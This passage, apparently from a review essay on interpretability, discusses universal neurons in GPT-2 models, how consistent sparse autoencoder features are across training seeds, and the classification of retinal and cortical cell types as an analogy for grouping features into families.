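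Many universal neurons have near duplicates in the same network. For example, 105 neurons respond to the token that marks the beginning of a text. The matching rule picks each neuron's best partner separately, so several neurons in one network can match the same neuron in another. A high count of universal neurons therefore doesn't show that a family has the same number of members in each network.

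### Roles that recur without matched neurons

Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their direct effects on the logits, which they estimated from the weights alone. Three patterns stood out:

- A prediction neuron raises the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others almost unchanged.
- A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket.
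- A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. This order was very consistent across the five GPT2-medium models trained from different seeds, and largely the same in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

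That result concerns families, not individual neurons. The researchers counted the neurons of each kind in each layer but did not pair neurons across networks. A family can therefore recur even when its members have no close counterparts in the other networks.

For example, suppose one network has twelve curve detectors, centred on 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, and each one's activation falls steadily to zero at 30° from its centre. A second network has the same arrangement shifted by 15°. If all orientations are equally common, each neuron's highest correlation with a neuron in the other network is about 0.68. With a baseline of 0.2, its excess is 0.48, so none of the twelve neurons counts as universal, even though both networks divide up orientation in the same way. The figure of 1–5% is therefore a poor guide to how many families recur.

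The researchers also ran causal tests on two rarer roles. One neuron in GPT2-medium's last layer has very large output weights but hardly changes the logits directly. It makes the residual stream larger, so the final normalisation step scales everything else down and the next-token prediction becomes less certain. When the researchers fixed this neuron's activation at high values, uncertainty rose much more than it did for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the prediction more certain. GPT2-small has a similar pair.

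The other role is to turn attention heads off. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, and many heads have almost no effect when they attend to the beginning of the text. Some neurons increase attention to that position, which reduces the head's output. When the researchers removed one such neuron's contribution to a head, the head attended less to the beginning and its output grew.

### Universal neurons during training

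In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured excess correlation in five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.6% and then 5.7%. The threshold affected this share much more than training time did. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, but only 2.4% passed 0.6.

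More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90% were in the last two layers. These rates are far higher than if the universal neurons at each checkpoint were chosen at random. However, each checkpoint continues from the weights of the one before, so a neuron that had almost stopped changing would stay universal regardless of its function. To show that universal neurons are especially stable, the researchers would have to compare how much universal and other neurons change over the same steps.

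Nandan and colleagues also set all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Ablating the non-universal neurons had little effect. The paper describes this control as "all non-universal neurons", which would be about 95% of the total. It would be very surprising if removing that many neurons had little effect, so the comparison needs clarification before it can count as strong evidence. A better control would be a matched random set of non-universal neurons with similar weight sizes, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have unusually large weights. Nandan and colleagues did not ablate families separately, which they suggest as future work.

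### The same layout with different parts

The overall organisation may be similar across runs even when individual components do different jobs in each. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied this in four versions of a tiny two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and no MLP neurons. The versions differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data.

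The researchers described each token in its context by 16 numbers, one per head. To get a head's number, they made small random changes to its weights and measured how the model's error on that token varied along with its error on text in general. Roughly, a negative number means the head helps predict the token, and a positive one means it works against that prediction. They then used UMAP, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to place tokens with similar numbers near one another on a plane.

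The four drawings have similar layouts, with regions for the starts of words, the ends of words, repeated phrases and runs of spaces. The heads responsible for these regions differ between networks. Wang and colleagues attribute the common layout to the architecture and the data.

Some of the resemblance is weak evidence that the networks are organised alike internally. In the version the researchers study most closely, one direction accounts for 95% of the variance and orders tokens by their average over all the heads. Two networks could produce the same order while dividing the work among their heads quite differently. The separation of repeated phrases from other tokens is more informative, because it corresponds to a known group of heads that copy earlier text. The researchers add that UMAP can distort distances, and that their tokenizer may explain why spaces are so prominent.

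### Changing only the dictionary's seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so that only the SAEs' initial weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the two SAEs' features one-to-one with the highest possible average similarity.

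Each feature has an encoder direction, used to read the activations, and a decoder direction, used to write the reconstruction. A feature in one dictionary counts as shared if both directions match it to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared between two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia-160M. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

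The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Features without a counterpart in the other dictionary can still be easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

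### How much agreement is possible?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this view is too pessimistic and that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs. They report an agreement score of 0.80 for Pythia-160M with TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of active features per token.

Their score is the average similarity of matched features, so it isn't comparable with a share of 42%. If 60% of features matched perfectly and the others had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would pass the threshold of 0.7. Their score also uses only the decoder directions. These differences in measurement don't explain the whole gap, because about 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionaries were also smaller, with 16,384 features, and came from a different part of the model, and they had chosen the training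 settings that gave the highest agreement.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap across seeds with older SAEs that penalise total activation than with TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. The experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which result is more general.

Frequent features are more reliable than rare ones in both studies. In Song and colleagues' Pythia dictionaries, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent.

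They also give a theoretical reason to hope for agreement. If every input is an exact combination of at most k features, and different combinations always give different activations, then enough examples determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its features. The guarantee relies on k·C(d, k)² examples, where d is the dictionary's size and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from it. With 16,384 features and only two active at a time, that is about 36 million billion examples, whereas the researchers trained on 500 million tokens. Agreement may be possible with much less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for real dictionaries.

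### Why disagreement says little about the model

When only the dictionary's seed changes, the network and its activations are identical in both runs. The disagreement must therefore come from how the dictionary was trained. It could still reflect the network indirectly, if the activations have no single best decomposition, but artificial data shows that this need not be so. Song and colleagues generated activations from known directions and trained TopK SAEs on them:

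| True directions | Features in dictionary | Similarity to true directions | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | About 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the second row, every run recovers the true directions well, but the runs agree much less with each other. The researchers explain that several features can match one direction almost equally well, and different runs end up with different ones. Similarity to the truth also counts only the 80 best matches, while similarity between runs includes the 80 spare features. An analyst who saw only the between-run similarity of 0.77 might wrongly conclude that the data had no definite features.

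A group of features can also recur when none of its members do, because different features can span the same space. Suppose four features in one dictionary point along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and four in another point along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Every feature has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every feature in the other dictionary, so none is shared, but each set can reconstruct everything the other can.

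In real dictionaries, a family's subspace may recur across seeds even when its individual features don't. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which features that changed with the seed clustered in small subspaces that did recur. Those features also contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. If such subspaces generally recur, researchers should test whether a family's subspace returns before they reject the family because its members don't.

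Good reconstruction can't replace such a test. Ghosh and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B dictionaries trained on fewer tokens with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference, but just 2% of features had a strict match. With 50 million, reconstruction was very close to the reference, but still only 29% of features had one.

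### What recurrence can establish

A family that appears in every network is unlikely to be an accident of the seed, but it may still come from something all the runs share. The GPT-2 models learned from the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture, so a neuron for a common word could be useful in all of them. The same applies to SAE dictionaries. SAE training rewards feature absorption, so a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short" could recur across runs because of the training method.

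Some families recur because of how the analyst sorts the neurons. For example, one could divide any network's neurons by whether the token they promote most begins with a letter from A to M or from N to Z. Both groups would appear in every network, probably in similar proportions, even if the division is meaningless. The random-weight check suggested for supernodes would detect such families, because they would also appear in untrained networks.

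Recurrence doesn't make a family a causal unit. Circle detectors in InceptionV1 need differently oriented curves at different places in the image, so the curve detectors that feed them aren't interchangeable. Neurons that predict years and neurons that suppress them may also fire in similar contexts, so grouping them by their activations would combine opposite effects.

Conversely, a group can be a causal unit in one network without recurring in others. Each of the four tiny transformers depends on its heads that copy earlier text, but these heads differ from one network to the next.

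The two neurons that control GPT2-medium's certainty come closer to acting as one variable. Their output directions have a cosine similarity of −0.89. If their output weight vectors were equally long, a single direction would capture about 94% of their combined squared length, so the difference between the two activations would nearly determine the pair's output. The evidence for treating them as a unit comes from these weights and from interventions on each neuron, and doesn't depend on whether other networks have such a pair.

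## What does the classification of nerve cells show about such groupings?

Biologists have sorted nerve cells into types for more than a century, and they face many of the same problems as people who group features. But they have a large advantage because they can measure the same cell in several very different ways and check whether each measurement puts it in the same group. In the retina, different measurements mostly give the same few dozen types of output cell. In the cerebral cortex, they give the same broad families, but the divisions within families are much less clear.

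### Defining a type of cell

Cells of one type have a similar structure and function, which distinguish them from other types. *Do Single-cell Experiments Challenge the Concept of Cell Type?* points out that all the cells in an animal contain much the same genetic material. Early biologists therefore told types apart by their appearance and function. Researchers now also compare electrical behaviour, connections and gene expression, meaning which genes are active. They measure gene expression by sequencing RNA from the cell's transcriptome, the full set of RNA copies it makes of its active genes.

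In *What is a cell type and how to define it?*, Zeng (2022) recommends starting from transcriptomes because one experiment can cover thousands of genes in hundreds of thousands of cells, and nobody has to choose in advance which genes matter. But clustering transcriptomes doesn't settle how many types there are. Zeng notes that researchers can in theory subdivide the clusters forever and that they get more clusters as they sequence more cells, which is very close to feature splitting.

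Other measurements help because a boundary that appears in one by accident is unlikely to appear in another. Suppose a researcher uses gene data to divide 100 cells into two equal groups. If the division reflects only noise, someone guessing each cell's group from its shape will be right about half the time. If the guesses are right for 95 cells, the two groups must differ in something that affects both genes and shape.

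Even then, there may be no gap between the groups. If genes and shape both change gradually along the same scale, cutting the cells into two groups in the middle also gives groups that can be predicted well from shape, with mistakes only near the cut.

Biologists expect the criteria to agree because they think the criteria share a common cause. In the evolutionary account Zeng describes, a new cell type appears when some cells acquire their own combination of master genes, which switch many other genes on or off. The master genes maintain the cell's identity and help determine its shape and connections as it develops.

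Some measurements may have nothing to do with type. Gene expression changes with the time of day, age and disease, so a cluster may represent a temporary state. Zeng adds that some connections and responses probably shouldn't define types, because they may come from experience or from the interaction of many cells. This is reasonable, but researchers could use it as an excuse to drop any criterion that groups the cells differently from the others. A comparison between criteria is more convincing if researchers decide which ones count before they see the results.

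### Ganglion cells in the retina

Retinal ganglion cells carry the eye's output to the brain. In *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells*, Goetz, Jessen and colleagues (2022) recorded from 1,859 of them, one at a time, while showing spots of light of different sizes. They sorted the cells by hand into 42 types. Responses to the spots were enough to define 34 types, and preferences for particular directions or orientations added eight more.

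Spot size mattered a great deal. One cell type responds when a small spot appears but when a large spot disappears, so an experiment with only large stimuli would have grouped it with the cells that respond to darkness.

The researchers then examined the shape and gene expression of some of the same cells. They matched the shapes of recorded cells to a published collection of 381 ganglion cells reconstructed by electron microscopy. They also sequenced RNA from 103 recorded cells and compared it with gene-expression clusters from a study of 35,699 cells. For 30 of the 32 types with at least two usable images, cells of the same type were more alike in shape than ganglion cells in general. Many types also matched a particular one of these clusters. Studies of gene expression had found about 45 types, close to the 42 that Goetz and colleagues found from light responses.

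Similar totals from different methods are weak evidence by themselves that a grouping of cells into types is correct. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* lists earlier estimates for the mouse: about 12 types from shape, more than 12 from electrical recordings, at least 16 from genetic markers and at least 30 from imaging the cells' activity. The estimates from shape and recordings roughly agreed, but both now look far too low. Two methods can also give the same total while dividing the cells differently. Measuring the same cells with both methods is a better test because it shows which cells belong together.

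Automatic checks on the hand sorting gave mixed results. When Goetz and colleagues placed the cells on a two-dimensional map and clustered them, they found 33 clusters that overlapped well with their 34 labels (an average score of 0.89 out of 1). But in their discussion they describe the map as supervised, which would normally mean the labels helped to shape it. If so, some of the overlap came from using the labels to make the map. A classifier trained on 883 of the cells identified 59% of new cells correctly, compared with 3% for guessing. It never correctly identified cells of nine of the types, and the researchers consider the small training set its main limitation.

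Bipolar cells, which process signals from the light-sensitive cells, are a clearer example. According to *Cell ontology in an age of data-driven cell classification*, Shekhar and colleagues clustered the transcriptomes of 25,000 bipolar cells and found 15 types. They then used marker genes to find cells of each type under a microscope. The clustering recovered the classical types, which biologists had defined largely by shape and connections, and divided some of them further.

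### Spacing as an independent check

Many types of retinal cell form a mosaic, in which cells of the same type sit at regular intervals and so cover the whole visual field. Researchers can use this regular spacing to check the types independently of how the cells were sorted.

The spacing between cells can reveal whether a researcher has mistakenly merged two types or split one. Suppose neighbouring cells of type A sit about 100 micrometres apart, as do neighbouring cells of type B, but the two types are positioned independently of each other. If the researcher treats A and B as one type, some cells in the merged group will sit almost on top of each other. If the researcher instead splits A at random into two types, each will have large gaps.

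One group in the electron microscopy collection seems to merge distinct cell types. Its cells overlap far more than those of other types, and the researchers who assembled the collection suspected that it contained at least two types with indistinguishable shapes. Goetz and colleagues matched it to two types, one that responds most strongly to horizontal edges and one that responds most strongly to vertical edges.

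Another group makes up 5.8% of the reconstructed cells and forms a regular mosaic, yet Goetz and colleagues could not find it in thousands of recordings. They suspect that the spots of light they used don't excite these cells. Test inputs can therefore miss a real group. Prompts used to look for a feature family could also miss it if they never activate some of its members.

### Where the retinal evidence disagrees

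Groupings based on different criteria don't always match one to one. Three of the direction-selective types prefer directions about 120 degrees apart, but all three match the same gene cluster. The cluster may need dividing, or the cells may differ in their wiring but hardly at all in the genes they express as adults.

There is even less agreement about which retinal types are related. Goetz and colleagues listed each type's nearest neighbours by light response, by the depth at which its branches spread and by gene expression, then checked how much the lists overlapped. For many types, the overlap was little greater than when they shuffled the labels. The low overlap may be partly because they reduced each kind of data to two dimensions. Still, the evidence for individual types is much better than the evidence for any family tree of them.

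Repeating the classification in another retina is also harder than one might expect from the neat totals. In *Non-parametric Physiological Classification of Retinal Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina*, Jouty, Hilgen and colleagues (2018) automatically clustered the responses of around 1,000 ganglion cells per recording. They recovered the major known types but found substantial differences between retinas.

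### Families and gradients in the cortex

The largest catalogue of cell types in the mouse brain has four nested levels. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the transcriptomes of about 4 million cells to define 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. They adjusted the memberships of a small fraction of clusters after inspecting the results. They also arranged the classes into seven overlapping "neighbourhoods" to make them easier to study, but left the neighbourhoods out of the hierarchy because they don't strictly follow the measured distances between types. This separates a convenient summary from a claim about the cells, a distinction that many diagrams of supernodes don't make.

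The atlas doesn't show that each of the 5,322 clusters is distinct in any other respect. In *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020) used Patch-seq to test a smaller classification of this sort. They recorded each neuron's electrical behaviour, filled the cell with a dye that reveals its shape and extracted its RNA. Their final set of 1,227 neurons covered 77 of the 90 gene-expression types in the region, and they reconstructed the shapes of about half of the neurons.

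Neurons from different broad families usually differed in both electrical behaviour and shape, although two families of excitatory neurons overlapped strongly in electrical behaviour. One type lay between two families in gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour.

Within a family, neurons usually varied gradually from one type to the next, with no clear boundaries between types. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, distance in gene expression had a correlation of 0.60 with distance in electrical behaviour. In one family of excitatory neurons, gene expression changed smoothly with depth in the cortex, and differences in expression between types had a correlation of 0.70 with differences in depth.

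Independent measurements agree on these gradients, as they do on the retinal types, so the variation isn't meaningless just because it lacks clear boundaries. Scala and colleagues compare the cortex to a banana tree, which has a few large leaves, rather than an olive tree, which has many small ones.

Scala and colleagues also found orderly variation within single types. In one type, the neurons with the weakest rebound after a negative current were also the closest in gene expression to a neighbouring type with weak rebound. They can't completely rule out technical problems with Patch-seq, but while random measurement error could blur a boundary, it probably wouldn't produce such an orderly gradient.

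### Lumpers and splitters

Taxonomists have long divided into lumpers, who prefer a few broad groups, and splitters, who separate groups whenever they find a consistent difference. Zeng and Sanes (2017) borrowed rules from the classification of species, proposing to define cell types by discontinuous variation in several measured properties and arrange them in a hierarchy. Many of the finest clusters in the cortex would not count as separate types by that rule.

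Research on the retina gives some support for splitting cells into more types. Estimates of the number of ganglion cell types rose from about a dozen to more than 40, and cell shape and spacing supported many of the finer divisions. Goetz and colleagues found several sets of cells that responded very similarly to light but matched different shapes and, in many cases, different gene clusters, so treating each set as one type would have been a mistake.

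Lumpers reasonably reply that clustering can always produce finer groups, whether or not those groups will recur. *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses* uses a classification with 46 functional groups, 32 of ganglion cells and 14 of amacrine cells. Earlier researchers reached this number by merging finer clusters of responses into classes they could reproduce.

Zeng thinks a hierarchy is more meaningful than an exact number of types, and suggests using other measurements to choose how finely to divide it. A study of inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex did this and settled on an intermediate level at which gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour predicted one another well. Scala and colleagues are more doubtful about cataloguing every type, which may be impossible if many types have no boundaries between them.

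Researchers could choose the level of detail for feature families in a similar way, by splitting them until the narrower features no longer differ in their effects on later computation. They would measure those effects on prompts not used to form the groups.

### Looking for types in a fitted model

Cells in the cortex might still form discrete types by what they respond to, even if their genes and shapes vary gradually. To look for such types, neuroscientists train an artificial network to predict how thousands of real neurons respond to images, then cluster the numbers the network learns for each neuron.

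Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, used networks with a core that all the neurons share. The core turns an image into a list of visual features at each location. For each neuron i, the model learns a location and a list of weights zᵢ, and predicts the response

r̂ᵢ = zᵢ · φᵢ,

where φᵢ contains the core's features at that location. Two neurons with the same weights respond to the same patterns in different parts of the image, so clustering the weights should reveal types.

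Several earlier studies had tried this on the mouse visual cortex, and none found well-separated clusters. The model might have been at fault, since nothing in its training favoured clusters. Nellen and colleagues therefore added a term that does:

L = L(prediction) + β·L(clustering).

The clustering term takes the model's current estimate of a neuron's probability of belonging to each cluster and pushes the neuron further towards its most likely cluster. If a neuron has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for two equally large clusters, the target is 0.94 and 0.06. The setting β controls the strength of this push. If discrete types exist, the push should improve the predictions or make separate training runs agree better about which neurons belong together.

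They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, as Birardi and Paulo did for their feature roles. Biologists accept that marmoset ganglion cells come in discrete types, and on these cells three runs agreed almost perfectly (0.96). The clusters also matched four known types, although one of these had only five cells.

Nellen and colleagues then applied the method to neurons from the primary visual cortex of seven mice, trying 5 to 60 clusters in steps of five. Runs agreed roughly twice as much as with ordinary clustering, but agreement had no clear peak as the number of clusters changed. Pushing the neurons harder into clusters made the clusters look more separate in two-dimensional plots, but beyond a certain strength the predictions got worse and agreement stopped improving. The researchers conclude that the stronger push was removing real differences between neurons, and that this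 area probably lacks discrete functional types.

Some agreement between runs is not evidence of types, because a smooth gradient can produce it too. Suppose neurons are spread evenly around a circle of preferred orientations. If one run cuts the circle into 12 equal groups and another makes the same cuts shifted by half a group, the index is about 0.45. If the shift is random, it averages about 0.64. A peak in agreement at a particular number of clusters would be stronger evidence of types, so the lack of a peak is informative.

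The negative result would be stronger with a harder positive control. Researchers have estimated that the mouse visual cortex has 20 to 50 types of excitatory neuron, and a method that finds four very different types in a retina may miss 30 similar ones. Nellen and colleagues also applied their method to the mouse retina, which has dozens of accepted types, but few of those cells had labels to check the clusters against. Testing the method on simulated neurons of 30 known types, with realistic noise, would show whether it can find that many.

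The clusters can also depend on the model. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, one way of connecting neurons to the core gave more consistent clusters than another, even though its predictions were worse.

### Where the comparison with features fails

A type of ganglion cell is more like a heuristic type than a supernode. Its members do the same job in different parts of the retina, so swapping their signals would scramble the image. The evidence for cell types therefore doesn't support the idea that members of a group are interchangeable.

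Cells are also units before anyone classifies them, so biologists who disagree about types can measure the same cells again. Many dictionary features, however, don't reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary, so a researcher who sorts features into families may be sorting units that the next dictionary would not contain. Neurons in an artificial network are more like cells in this respect, because the network determines what they are.

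The greater difficulty is finding an independent second criterion. Gene expression is useful in the retina because it is evidence independent of responses to light. A dictionary feature's activating texts, output direction and connections to other features all come from the same training. When the "short" feature absorbed "starts with S", training changed both when the general feature fired and the specific feature's output direction. An analyst who compared the features' activations with their directions would find close agreement, even though the split between the features was an artefact.

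Some criteria for grouping neurons in a network are more nearly independent than others. The match that Feucht and colleagues found between the activations and output directions of arithmetic neurons is more like the match between the light responses and shapes of retinal cells, although the same training produced both properties in the network. An equivalent of the retinal mosaic would be a property that a true family should have but that nobody used to define it. For example, if a family covers positions on a circle, its members should leave no large gaps.

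Development and evolution have only loose parallels in artificial networks. Saved checkpoints show how neurons acquire their roles during training, usually in more detail than biologists can get from an embryo. But two mice inherit nearly the same genetic instructions for building cell types, while networks trained from different seeds have no common ancestor from which to inherit their neurons. A neuron that recurs across seeds is more like convergent evolution, in which similar demands independently produce similar parts. Its recurrence suggests that the role is useful for the task, and perhaps easy to learn, but doesn't show that anything specified the role in advance.

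Researchers can run the same input through an artificial network twice, change a single activation the second time and record every later effect, which is not practical in a brain. Goetz and colleagues classified cells by measuring them, without testing whether one cell could take another's place. Features have no genes to provide separate evidence, so changing their activations is probably the best available substitute.
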